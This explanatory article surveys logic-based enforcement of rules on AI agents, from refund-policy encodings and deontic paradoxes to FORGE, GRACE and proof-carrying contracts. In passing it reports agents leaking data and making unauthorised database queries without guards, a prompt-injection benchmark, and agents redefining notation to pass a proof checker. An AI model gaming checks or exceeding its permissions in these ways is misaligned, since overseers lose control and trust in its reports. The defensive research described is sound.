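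To encode the law, the lawyers and programmers had to settle that "two years" means 730 days, because a regulation fixes the year at 365, and that the periods of owning and living in the home need not overlap. They also found a bug in the official software for French family benefits. *CUTECat* adapts an automated testing method to programs that encode law. The method runs a program on specific inputs, then uses a solver to find other inputs that would send it down a different path, so it can find conflicts between two exceptions before they affect a real household.

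### When a fact is missing

In classical logic, a missing fact could be either true or false, but many rule languages use *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if the program cannot derive it from the recorded facts and the rules. This makes sense if the record contains everything relevant, which is called the closed-world assumption.

The two approaches can give different verdicts. Take the repaired rules and orders that are all 17 days old:

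| The customer's software | Missing from the record | Classical logic | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened and defective | Nothing | Permitted | Permitted |
| Opened and defective | That it is defective | No verdict follows | Not permitted |
| Opened and working | That it is opened | No verdict follows | Permitted |

In the second row, the customer loses a refund because nobody entered the technician's finding. In the third, the shop gives a refund that its policy forbids because nobody noted that the seal was broken. The shop can prevent the improper refund by requiring a positive fact, Sealed, instead of relying on the absence of Opened, so that a gap in the record leads to a refusal.

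*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a rule that denies a protected action unless the record contains an approval. Courts have long had conventions, called burdens of proof, about who loses when nobody can show a fact. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes PROLEG, a legal language that models these burdens with default values.

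Negation as failure becomes ambiguous when rules refer to each other in a circle. The rules "Barred if not Permitted" and "Permitted if not Barred" support two answers equally well, Barred and Permitted. Datalog, a rule language first used to query databases, usually avoids this through *stratified* negation. The author arranges the rules in layers, and a rule may negate only statements that lower layers have already settled, so there is always exactly one result. *Answer set programs* allow the circle and return both answers, which can be useful where the law leaves a choice. The language s(LAW), for instance, generates several answers to represent legal ambiguity and the discretion of officials.

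### What the languages express and what they cost

| Language | What it expresses well | What checking costs |
|---|---|---|
| SMT-LIB, the common input format for solvers | Numbers, dates and yes-or-no conditions in classical logic | Often fast, but exponential time at worst, and sometimes the answer is "unknown" |
| Datalog | Relations and chains of them, such as who approved what for whom | Always finishes, in time polynomial in the number of facts |
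| Answer set programs | Defaults, choices and several acceptable outcomes | Finishes for finite problems, but can take exponential time |
| Temporal logic | The order of actions | Cheap on a log of past actions, much more expensive for every possible future |
| Deontic logic | Duties, permissions and breaches | Exponential time at worst in the standard system; proof methods for some newer systems are immature |
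| Catala | General rules with exceptions, and amounts of money | One run of a program that cannot loop forever |
| Lean | Any precise mathematical statement | Usually quick for a finished proof, but no general method finds one |

Temporal logic is the natural choice for a rule such as "no refund before the returned parcel arrives". A program checks it by looking back through the log whenever the agent proposes a refund. Without a deadline, nobody can show that the shop has broken the rule "every returned parcel leads to a refund", because the refund may still come. A program that checks actions as they happen can therefore enforce this rule only after someone adds a limit such as 14 days. Plain Datalog has no built-in notion of time, so rule writers have to handle dates and rate limits themselves. Palumbo and colleagues list this as something to improve.

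As a rule language becomes more expressive, a program can decide less by itself. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, argue that a program which decides on its own whether an action is allowed can enforce only rules simple enough to decide on the spot. They write contracts in Lean, where a clause can be any precise statement, and leave the agent to find the proof that its action is allowed. The agent may then fail to find a proof in time, even for an allowed action. That risk isn't worth taking for three refund rules, for which Datalog or SMT-LIB would be enough.

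### Duties that begin when another duty is broken

Many policies contain a fallback for when someone breaks a rule. Suppose the shop must pay approved refunds within 14 days and must otherwise add compensation. Deontic logic writes O for "it ought to be that". Let k stand for "the shop pays on time" and a for "the shop pays compensation". One month the shop is late:

1. O k: the shop ought to pay on time.
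2. O(k → ¬a): it ought to be that if the shop pays on time, it pays no compensation.
3. ¬k → O a: if the shop does not pay on time, it ought to pay compensation.
4. ¬k: the shop does not pay on time.

These sentences are consistent in English, but in standard deontic logic, lines 1 and 2 imply O ¬a, while lines 3 and 4 imply O a. So the shop both ought to pay compensation and ought not to, which an axiom of the system rules out. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this kind in 1963. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through an example with the same structure, about a broken promise to a friend.

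The problem comes from how the system defines O. A statement ought to be true if it is true in every ideal situation, and in an ideal situation the shop has paid on time and owes nothing extra. Line 3 is about a situation that is already less than ideal, but the system has to use O for both kinds of situation.

Simple repairs don't work well. Dropping the axiom removes the contradiction, but a single conflict of duties then makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 2 as k → O ¬a avoids the conflict but makes the line redundant, because it then follows from line 4 alone (an implication with a false condition counts as true). The original version also yields O(k ∧ a), a duty both to pay on time and to compensate the customer for paying late.

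Carmo and Jones proposed separate operators for ideal and actual duties. The shop's ideal duty is to pay on time without compensation, and its actual duty is now to pay compensation, so there is no contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which duty should guide action. Input/output logics, which Piazza and Sabatini also discuss, treat norms as rules that turn a situation into a list of duties, instead of as statements that are true or false.

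An engineer can often avoid the problem by recording the breach as an ordinary fact. "If more than 14 days have passed and the refund is unpaid, then CompensationDue" works in most of the languages in the table. But these rules no longer show that paying late was wrong, so an agent told to find the cheapest compliant option might pay late and add the compensation. A shop that wants to prevent this must also encode the breach as something to avoid.

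### Results on real policies

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) tests dividing the work between language models and a solver. A strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, translates the written policy into an answer set program once and produces a form listing the facts the program needs. For each question, a second language model fills in the form without seeing the policy, and the solver works out the result.

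They tried this with four open-weight models on airline baggage fees, income tax, player transfers under NBA rules, and a workplace conduct policy. On baggage fees, the three larger models got 94% to 100% of cases exactly right, compared with at most 38% when they read the policy and answered directly. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 1% to 61%. The method also used about a tenth as much text per baggage question, because the model no longer had to read the whole policy each time.

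Rewording the questions also affected the solver method much less. Nair and colleagues changed the questions in six ways, for example by adding distractions or a frustrated tone. On tax, the models that answered directly got none of the reworded questions right, while the solver method scored 24% to 29%, close to its accuracy on the originals. The solver always gives the same result for the same facts, so rewording can only cause errors when the model fills in the form.

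All four models scored 31% on the tax cases, although they differ greatly in size. They shared one translated program, so the most likely explanation is that the program was wrong or incomplete for most of the cases. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their translations. On NBA transfers the method scored 36% to 50%, which is still better than direct answers but far too low for unsupervised use.

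Nearly a third of the baggage questions had more than one answer. The policy lets a passenger with several bags check one for free but does not specify which one. The program picked the cheapest option for the passenger, which is sensible, but an airline might prefer to make that choice deliberately.

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, tests models that write the rules as code anew for each case. Its 6,232 tasks come from US federal tax, airline baggage policies, immigration appeals and state housing law, and each has a reference program in the logic language Prolog. The best score on the hard tax calculations was 44.4%. Writing code helped on some tasks and hurt on others. OpenAI's o3 got 91% of the hard baggage cases right when it wrote Prolog after seeing worked examples, against 38% when it answered directly, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better without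 code on yes-or-no tax questions. Nair and colleagues give 40% as the best earlier result for code on baggage fees, but that figure comes from a test without worked examples, so their comparison understates how well the older method works.

Dou and colleagues also found that models writing Prolog failed to produce a usable answer more often than models answering directly, but were wrong less often. For a program that guards payments, failing to answer is much better than answering wrongly, because the payment does not go out.

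Scores like these go out of date quickly. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) let models search the statute as a file instead of reading it all at once. GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax calculations rose from 30% to 60%, with extended reasoning switched off in both cases. Weaker models got worse, and one fell from 34% to 11%.

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, uses encoded rules to block an agent's actions. It keeps a graph of which messages and documents may have influenced each action. Before an action runs, a Datalog program checks for reasons to allow or deny it. One rule denies an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. In a test of this rule, an agent instructed not to leak data leaked it in all five runs without FORGE and never with it. In a medical research system, agents made 40 unauthorised queries to a drug database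 over 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. The check itself typically took less than a millisecond.

Protection can make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the data that agents read, FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. On customer-service tasks for an airline, however, success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, because a blocked agent receives feedback and can try again.

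In FORGE, a denial always overrides a permission, so the refund exception has to go inside the denying rule, as "deny if Opened and not Defective". A separate rule allowing refunds for defective software could not override a plain "deny if Opened". If no rule applies, the system uses the operator's chosen default.

Palumbo and colleagues warn that their guarantee covers only the policy as written. FORGE will allow an unsafe action if the policy permits it, and it cannot supply a condition that the policy's author forgot. If someone at the shop enters a refund window of 3 days instead of 30, the system will refuse a valid refund on day 4 just as it would an invalid one on day 45, whereas a clerk would probably notice the mistake after a few complaints. Language models can introduce such errors when they translate a policy, so the encoded version needs checking before anyone enforces it.

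### When the rules miss their purpose

Correctly encoded rules can still fail to do what their writers wanted. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called one cause the *open texture* of language. In his best-known example, a rule bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. Hart thought better drafting could not remove this uncertainty entirely, because legislators cannot foresee every combination of facts and have not decided what they want in unforeseen cases.

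A shop that must allow customers "a reasonable time" to report a defect has two main options. It can encode a number, such as 14 days, which is easy to check but will be unfair to someone who spent those days in hospital. Or it can make Reasonable a yes-or-no fact and have a person or a language model supply it. The proof is then correct given that judgement, but the outcome depends mostly on the judgement. In the workplace conduct test by Nair and colleagues, for example, the rules were simple and the difficulty was in classifying what people had done, so all the models scored between 93% and 97% with or without the solver. Catala's designers limit it to areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law mostly defines its terms and leaves little to human judgement.

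Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties to a contract appoint an *expert* for such questions. The expert can be a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and its verdict counts as true under the contract. In their example, an expert rates hotels for a family trip, and the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The system records each rating, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. A hotel could still write its description to get a higher rating, so they suggest first testing experts on borderline and deliberately misleading cases.

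Rules may also fail to cover a case. The shop's manual has nothing on software that a customer received as a gift and wants to exchange for credit. Standard deontic logic cannot represent such a gap, because it treats an act as permitted whenever there is no duty against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Deontic Logic* lists these "normative gaps" among the things that are difficult to express in the standard system. Enforcement software needs a default for them. Refusal is usually safer when money would leave the shop, but nobody there has decided that gift exchanges should be refused.

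Ciliberto and colleagues also describe results that comply with the rules but are useless. In their example, a family's travel contract requires a flight and a hotel, and the agent books them for different dates. Both bookings satisfy the contract and every proof is valid, but the family cannot use the trip. The need for a clause requiring matching dates is obvious after the failure but easy to overlook beforehand, because no human travel agent would need it.

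They suggest having an AI assistant look for such failures before anyone signs. The assistant would draft the formal clauses, explain them in plain language, and search for outcomes that comply with the clauses but might not be what the parties want. It could show the family a sample trip with a flight on 3 June and a hotel from 10 June. A solver can easily produce compliant examples, but it cannot identify the bad ones unless someone has already defined what counts as bad. A person therefore still has to review the examples, and a long contract allows far more outcomes than anyone can read.

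Reviewed templates reduce that work. Most shops have similar refund rules, and most trips need matching dates, so one careful review can cover many contracts. A template is less reliable when a new case differs in a way its reviewers had no reason to consider. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested whether the drafting assistants or the templates catch enough mistakes in practice.

The rules need a third verdict, besides "permitted" and "refused", that refers a case to a person when a term is vague, no rule covers the case or a fact is missing. Sending every action for approval would defeat the purpose of delegating work to an agent. A customer who opened the box but never used the licence key would get this third verdict, and a manager would decide. If the same question keeps coming up, the shop can turn the manager's answer into a fourth rule.

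## Reasons derived by the rule reasoner itself

Once a shop has encoded its rules, the obvious candidate for writing the reasons is the program that applies those rules. To conclude that a refund is permitted, the program has already worked through the relevant facts and rules, so it only has to print them. The reason is then a record of the inference that produced the decision. MYCIN produced its explanations the same way. Newer systems use a more exact logic, and some restrict what an AI agent can do.

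### Proof trees

The usual solvers for answer set programming, a rule language that handles defaults, are poorly suited to producing reasons. They replace each variable in the rules with all its possible values, then search for complete sets of statements that fit the resulting rules. *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation* (2014) points out that such a set is only a list and doesn't show why any statement is on it.

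*Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) uses a system called s(CASP), which works backward from a question. To find out whether a refund is permitted, for example, s(CASP) looks for a rule with that conclusion and tries to establish each of the rule's conditions in the same way, until it reaches facts. It returns its answer with the path of the successful search, called a *proof tree*.

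Suppose the shop gives s(CASP) two rules, "Permitted if Days ≤ 30 and not Barred" and "Barred if Opened and not Defective", and the facts of the 17-day-old order. The tree looks like this:

- Permitted, because
  - Days ≤ 30, because Days = 17 (order record)
  - not Barred, because
    - Opened (order record)
    - Defective (order record)

The second branch records that the bar on opened software did not apply. Neither rule has "not Barred" as its conclusion, so s(CASP) has to construct one that does. It assumes that the rules for Barred cover every way an order can be barred, and negates them. An order is barred if it is opened and not defective, so it escapes the bar if either condition fails. The compiler turns this into two *dual rules*:

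- not Barred if not Opened.
- not Barred if Opened and Defective.

The word "Opened" in the second dual rule is logically unnecessary. Arias and colleagues include such conditions to keep the search from repeating work and producing redundant reasons. The condition also lets the shop manager see that the program took into account the opened package, which the shortest proof of the same refund left out.

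For a sealed box in working order, the branch would end at "not Opened" because the record has no entry about the box. The manager can then see that the refund depends on a missing entry. s(CASP) also has a stronger form of negation that requires explicit evidence that a statement is false.

A proof tree gives one sufficient ground for each step and may leave out others. In one example, a program that advises an eye doctor recommends an implanted lens for Peter, who is short-sighted. The tree also justifies rejecting the alternatives. Peter is a student without rich parents, so he can't afford laser surgery. He likes sports, so glasses would be impractical, and he is afraid to touch his eyes, which rules out contact lenses. The program has a second ground for rejecting surgery, but s(CASP) omits it because one is enough. If Peter's parents became rich, the stated ground would no longer hold,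 but the program could still reject surgery on the second.

Some of s(CASP)'s justification trees contain circular reasoning. Arias and colleagues encode an example in which Bob either goes to the opera or stays home each day, and stays home on Monday. When they ask s(CASP) when Bob can go to the opera, it returns a single answer, any day except Monday. The standard solver clingo returns 64 sets, one for each combination of choices on the other six days, and a tool that explains clingo's results takes ten times as long as s(CASP) to justify them. But in the s(CASP) tree, Bob goes to the opera because he is not at home, and he is not at home because he goes to the opera. s(CASP) accepts this loop because it passes through an even number of negations. A checker and a human reader both have to know that such a branch records a choice rather than a finding.

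s(CASP) can also print its trees in English, using phrase patterns that the programmer can customise. A badly written pattern would mislead readers every time, but an auditor only has to read it once. Arias and colleagues tried the trees on a program that advises physicians about chronic heart failure, and *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) uses s(CASP) to decide whether a drone is ready to fly.

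### Horty's theory of reasons

The tree above is simple because someone had already written the exceptions into the rules. If the shop keeps its three rules separate and ranks them, the reasoner also has to determine which rule prevails. Horty's *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* gives exact definitions for this.

A *default theory* has three parts, written ⟨W, D, <⟩. W is a set of background facts. D is a set of default rules of the form X → Y, where X is the premise and Y is the conclusion. The priority order < ranks the rules, so δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ is stronger than rule δ. For the refund:

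- W = {Days ≤ 30, Opened, Defective}
- Rule 1: Days ≤ 30 → Permitted
- Rule 2: Opened → ¬Permitted
- Rule 3: Days ≤ 30 ∧ Opened ∧ Defective → Permitted
- Rule 1 < rule 2 < rule 3

A *scenario* S is any subset of the rules, which can be thought of as the rules that a reasoner has decided to follow. Three rules give eight scenarios. Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of rule δ, Conc(S) is the set of conclusions of all the rules in S, and ⊢ means "logically implies". The definitions are:

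- Triggered(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ Prem(δ)}. A rule is triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the rules in S.
- Conflicted(S) = {δ ∈ D : W ∪ Conc(S) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. A rule is conflicted if the opposite of its conclusion follows from them.
- Defeated(S) = {δ ∈ D : some δ′ ∈ Triggered(S) has δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ)}. A rule is defeated if a stronger triggered rule supports the opposite conclusion.
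- Binding(S) is the set of rules that are triggered, not conflicted and not defeated.

For Horty, a *reason* is the premise of a triggered rule. A binding rule provides a good reason. A scenario S is *proper* if it satisfies a groundedness condition and contains exactly the rules that are binding for someone who follows it, so that S = Binding(S).

Groundedness requires each rule in a proper scenario to be traceable to the facts, which excludes rules that support only themselves. Suppose the shop's only rule were "if Permitted, then Permitted". Following the rule would establish that the refund is permitted, which would in turn trigger the rule, so S = Binding(S) would hold even though no fact supported the refund. The three refund rules meet the groundedness requirement because their premises are all in the order record.

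The only proper scenario for the refund is {rule 3}. In that scenario, the rules have the following status:

| | Triggered | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Yes | No | Yes, by rule 2 | No |
| Rule 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by rule 3 | No |
| Rule 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Rule 2 defeats rule 1 even though rule 3 defeats rule 2. The definition requires only that the stronger rule be triggered, and rule 2 is triggered because the package is open. The order record triggers all three rules in every scenario, so rules 1 and 2 are always defeated and can't be in a proper scenario. The empty scenario isn't proper either, because it leaves out rule 3, which is binding there.

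A default theory can also have several proper scenarios, as when rules 1 and 2 both apply and nobody has ranked them. It can have none if, for example, one rule permits every refund and a stronger rule states that a permitted refund is not permitted. A program that releases money should refuse the refund when there is no proper scenario.

### Whether to cite rule 1

The reason from the proper scenario uses only rule 3, whereas the four-line proof of the same refund used rules 1 and 3. Both lead to the same verdict, but a customer or an auditor would read a different reason in each.

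The question is whether rule 1 should count again once rule 3 has defeated the rule that defeated it. Logicians call this *reinstatement*. Prakken's *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* discusses a case with the same structure, in which birds fly, penguins don't, magic penguins do, and Tweety is a magic penguin. Horty argued in 2001 that Tweety flies because it is a magic penguin, not because it is a bird.

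Reinstating an overridden rule can lead to unsupported conclusions, even though adding "because it is a bird" seems harmless for Tweety, who flies either way. In Horty's other example, Microsoft employees tend to be millionaires, new employees tend to have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in department X have at least half a million. If the first rule counted again, the reasoner would conclude that a new employee in department X is a millionaire, which the evidence doesn't support. The shop would have the same problem if rule 1 refunded the price and the postage but rule 3 refunded only the price, because reinstating rule 1 would then refund postage on opened software.

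Prakken agrees about Microsoft but argues that reinstatement is right in other cases. Suppose one rule allows at most six years in prison for theft, a stronger rule allows at most three if the thief was poor, and a still stronger rule requires more than four if the theft took place during a riot. A poor person who steals during a riot should then get more than four years but at most six, and the upper limit comes from the weakest rule. Prakken explains that a statistic about a narrower group replaces the statistic about the wider group, while reasons about punishment may merely outweigh each other. He recommends a language in which whoever writes the rules can state when one rule blocks another.

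In the shop's case, the reason should cite rule 1, because rule 3 is only an exception to rule 2 and rule 1 still grants the refund.

Horty's theory can express this with a conclusion of the form Out(δ), which removes rule δ from consideration. *The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) distinguishes this from defeat by a stronger opposing reason. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric is unreliable. Rachael may not know whether Tweety is a bird, so she has given no reason to think it isn't, but Eric's statement is no longer a reason to think it is.

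The shop can rewrite rule 3 as Defective → Out(rule 2). An excluded rule can't be triggered, so rule 2 no longer defeats rule 1, and the only proper scenario is {rule 1, rule 3}. In Horty's example of this structure, a captain orders a soldier to do something, a major forbids it, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major, so the captain's order stands.

The rewritten version is also easier to maintain, because only rule 1 contains the 30-day limit. If the shop extends the limit to 60 days, it has to change just that rule. In the earlier version, rule 3 has its own copy of the limit, so if the shop forgot to change it too, customers with opened, defective software would still have only 30 days.

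### Agents that act within their reasons

A reasoner of this kind can also control an agent whose behaviour is otherwise learned. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) adds Horty's logic to an agent trained by reward. In its example, a small grid world has two shores joined by a narrow bridge, and the agent has to deliver a package from the north shore to the south as fast as it can. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person in.

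The reasoning module receives the morally relevant facts, such as B (someone is on the bridge) and D (someone is drowning). Its rules, such as B → wait and D → rescue, connect these facts to types of action. Because the agent moves one square at a time, the module also needs a list, for every situation, of the single steps that could begin each type of action. It finds a proper scenario and allows only the steps that are on the lists for all the rules in that scenario. This filter is called a *shield*, and the agent may choose any step it allows.

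Suppose someone is drowning and another person on the bridge blocks the way. The agent has both rules but no ranking between them, so there are two proper scenarios, and the module picks one at random. If it picks the one in which the agent waits, the shield removes the step south, which is the only way to reach the drowning person. The agent can still move in other directions or stand still.

A *moral judge*, who may be a human observer, then corrects the agent by stating the action it should have taken (rescue) and the reason (D). The module adds the rule D → rescue if it is missing, and ranks it above every rule the agent followed in that scenario. The next time this situation arises, only the rescue rule is binding, and the agent goes to help.

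People already correct each other in this way, so a judge needs no training in logic. But the module generalises a lot from one case, because it applies the new ranking wherever the two rules conflict. If a second judge later objected that the agent should have waited, the module would rank each rule above the other, so the ranking would no longer be an order. Baum and colleagues acknowledged that human feedback may be inconsistent, and planned to begin with corrections generated from a handwritten set of rules. They described the algorithm but did not test it.

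In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built and tested a first version. The duty not to push anyone off the bridge forbids certain steps, so a shield can enforce it. Fulfilling the duty to rescue takes a series of steps, so the reasoning module hands that task to a network trained for it.

In simulated bridge worlds, the agent learned its rules from corrections and then followed them. The corrections came from a rule-based program, so the tests don't show how the agent would cope with human judges who disagree. Dargasz also compared it with a popular alternative that gives the agent a separate numerical reward for moral behaviour, and considers the results promising for the reason-based agent. The experiments also revealed limitations in the design and implementation.

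Explicit rankings make an agent's behaviour easier to correct. In one of the thesis's examples, an agent that ranks rescue above the duty not to push people might push one person off the bridge to save another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable. Many people would disagree, but they could identify the exact ranking they reject and correct it. Finding what to change would be much harder if the agent had learned the same behaviour from numerical rewards.

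### GRACE

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to almost any agent, including one built on a language model. GRACE has three parts. The Moral Module uses Horty's logic to produce a list of permitted types of action. The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, chooses a specific action. The Guard checks whether that action belongs to a permitted type and blocks it if not. A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, supplies corrections in the same form as before.

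The worked example is a hypothetical therapy assistant. It starts with two rules, one to protect private data and a stronger one to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the first rule forbids the assistant from disclosing it. The assistant can't send help without giving the location, so it does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only rule triggered here.

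In another message, the patient announces the same plan but asks for no intervention. The new rule outranks privacy, but nobody has ranked it against the rule about the patient's wishes. The Moral Module therefore permits either reporting the risk or respecting the request, and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. In the example, the Decision-Making Module chooses to call for help. The Guard would block the call if the number were not an emergency number.

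The formal reason for the call shows only that reporting was permitted. The system could equally have justified doing nothing. A single earlier correction left open a gap in the ranking, so the learned part of the system makes the most important decision in the example.

Jahn and colleagues cite two proof-of-concept implementations, one for agents trained by reward and one for language models, and are developing a full version. They report no measurements for GRACE, but plan to test how much the restrictions reduce an agent's performance, how reliably it follows its norms, and whether it can learn from real human overseers.

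### Decision code checked in advance

The reasoners above work out what is permitted as each case arises. If the decision-making program is simple enough, engineers can instead check before deployment how it would decide in every case. *Belief-desire-intention* agents suit this approach. Such an agent has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). It chooses among plans that a programmer wrote in advance, each with conditions for its use.

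*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot controlled by an agent of this kind. The robot uses machine learning only for narrower functions, such as recognising objects in camera images. The agent's program could be written in Gwendolen, a language that has a *model checker*. This tool explores everything a program can do and tests whether a stated property always holds. It examines the same code that the robot will run, but does so beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

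Suppose a refund agent has three yes-or-no beliefs: whether the order is recent, whether the package has been opened and whether the software is defective. The agent should pay in three of the eight possible combinations, when the order is recent and the package is either sealed or contains defective software. A model checker can confirm that the program never pays in the other five. Real agents change their beliefs as they work, so the model checker also has to cover sequences of beliefs.

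Such a check can show only that the agent never pays unless it *believes* the order is recent. The result also applies only to the program the tool examined, so an agent that acquires new rules from a judge's corrections would need another check after each change.

Luckcuck and colleagues use the example of a rover patrolling a nuclear waste store to describe how the agent could explain itself. The rover is on its way to waypoint B when its sensors detect an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. If an operator asks why, the agent can reply that there was an obstacle in the way and that it must not collide with obstacles, because it has stored the sensor reading, the belief it formed and the plan that belief triggered. It could also show the operator a picture, in case the obstacle was only a shadow.

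An inspector could also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste. The agent would run its reasoning on that instruction and report the condition that failed, so the inspector could test a safety rule without moving the rover. Standard agents would probably need modifications to do this, and the architecture was still a proposal when Luckcuck and colleagues described it.

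### What stays in the learned parts

A sceptic could object that these designs only move the learned part elsewhere. A neural network still has to recognise the facts, and another may choose among the permitted actions. If most of the difficulty is in those two steps, a precise logic between them adds little.

The designs give this objection some support. Baum and colleagues assume that the module receives correct facts, along with lists of the steps that could begin each type of action, and they leave the agent's learning of those lists to future work. In the therapy example, a rule applies if harm is "foreseeable", but recognising when it is foreseeable is a large part of a therapist's skill. The Guard may also have only a probability that an action belongs to a permitted type.

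Even so, the learned part is easier to test when it identifies facts instead of choosing actions. Engineers can compare a network's answers to "is someone in the water?" with labelled examples. This is harder for "what should the agent do?", because people disagree about the right answers. Although a factual error still leads directly to a wrong verdict, it is an error about something specific.

The division also helps locate faults. When the Moral Advisor objects to an action in GRACE, the Moral Module can check whether it had permitted that type of action. If it had, the rules need correcting. If it hadn't, the Decision-Making Module made a bad choice and the Guard failed to stop it. A single network that does everything has no such record.

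The importance of the choice among permitted actions depends on what the rules leave open. If nobody on the bridge is in danger, the agent only has to choose a route, and few people will ask for a moral reason. But if a shop's rules merely permit refunds, the agent can still favour customers who threaten bad reviews. The shop can prevent this by adding a rule that every permitted refund is also owed. The agent then has only one compliant option, and the proof shows why it had to pay. But managers can then no longer turn down a customer who returns something every week, unless they write a rule for that too.

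The therapy assistant could ask the Moral Advisor about an unresolved conflict before it acts, instead of waiting for a correction afterward. The network would then no longer make the choice. But the patient may already be on the way to the park, so the designers would still have to decide in advance what the assistant does if nobody answers in time.

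## Proofs that an agent must supply before it acts

In the designs above, a trusted program applies the rules and writes the reason. In another design, the untrusted agent must find the reason, and the trusted program only checks it. This approach comes from research on how to run untrusted software safely.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee introduced the method in 1996 as a way to run untrusted programs safely inside an operating system, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) worked it out in more detail. In both papers, the owner of the host computer publishes a safety policy, for example on which memory addresses a program may read. The producer sends the program with a proof that the program follows the policy, and the host runs it only if the proof passes a check. A digital signature would not be enough, because it only shows who wrote the program, and even trustworthy people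 make mistakes.

The proof has to be about this program and this policy, so the producer and the host each compute the statement that needs proving. A fixed procedure goes through the program and collects the conditions each instruction requires. For instance, an instruction that loads a number from memory adds the condition that the program may read that address. For a loop, the producer also supplies an invariant, a statement that is true each time the loop begins again. The producer then proves the full condition, and the host checks that the proof it received matches the condition it computed itself.

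If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, the check usually fails. If it still passes, the altered program is also safe, although it may no longer do what the producer intended.

After one successful check, the host can run the program repeatedly without further checks. In one early application, small programs inside an operating system selected which network messages to pass on. They ran ten times faster than equivalent programs in a restricted language that the system had to interpret and check step by step. The core of the proof checker can fit on a couple of pages. Finding the proofs is much harder than checking them, and Necula and Lee call it the main practical difficulty. Necula used a simple theorem prover for small examples but doubted that this approach would work for realistic programs. He had more hope for compilers that build the proof while they translate the program.

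An AI agent is like the stranger's program. Nobody can yet read a large network well enough to predict everything it will do, and a company that rents out an agent may not let customers inspect it. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who found it or why, so the customer can rely on the check without understanding the agent.

Necula's host has the whole program in advance, so a single proof covers every run. An agent, however, chooses its next step after reading an email or a search result, so there is no fixed program to prove anything about, and the agent needs a new proof for each action.

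### A contract for a family trip

Ciliberto and colleagues' contracts work this way. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights in hotels and a visa. The family can't inspect the agent. The agent can act only through a program called the Airlock, including when it uses the booking and payment services. The Airlock also holds the passport and the agency's 300-euro fee.

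The contract has three clauses that must be true at every moment:

- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Nobody but the designated consulate has received the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

It also has a goal, which is three confirmed nights and a granted visa. When the agent proves the goal holds, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family for approval, so the family can't withhold money the agency has earned. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the Airlock refunds the fee.

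Each tool comes with a model that describes every situation that can arise while the tool is running, including errors, half-finished operations, and outside changes such as a new email. The model may include situations that never occur in practice, but it must not leave out any that can occur.

The contract also defines the agent's view, which here includes the task records and the messages the agent has downloaded, but not the contents of the passport. The agent's proof can't assume facts outside this view.

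When the agent requests a tool call, the Airlock writes the statement that the agent has to prove, called the proof obligation. If agents could write it themselves, they could prove something true but irrelevant. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a similar problem in a system for submitting Lean proofs, where agents changed the notation so that the required statement no longer meant what it appeared to mean. The Airlock avoids this by building the obligation from the contract's own definitions.

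A small checker then examines the proof. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs exactly the call that the obligation describes, once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message. The agent can then correct the proof or try a different action.

### What the agent has to prove

The obligation is that the contract holds in every outcome the tool model allows, starting from every state compatible with what the agent sees. Write C(s) if all the clauses are true in state s, v for the agent's view, and D(i, s, s′) if the tool model allows state s′ during a call with input i that begins in state s. The agent has to prove that, for every state s with View(s) = v and C(s):

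1. there is at least one s′ with D(i, s, s′); and
2. for every s′, if D(i, s, s′), then C(s′).

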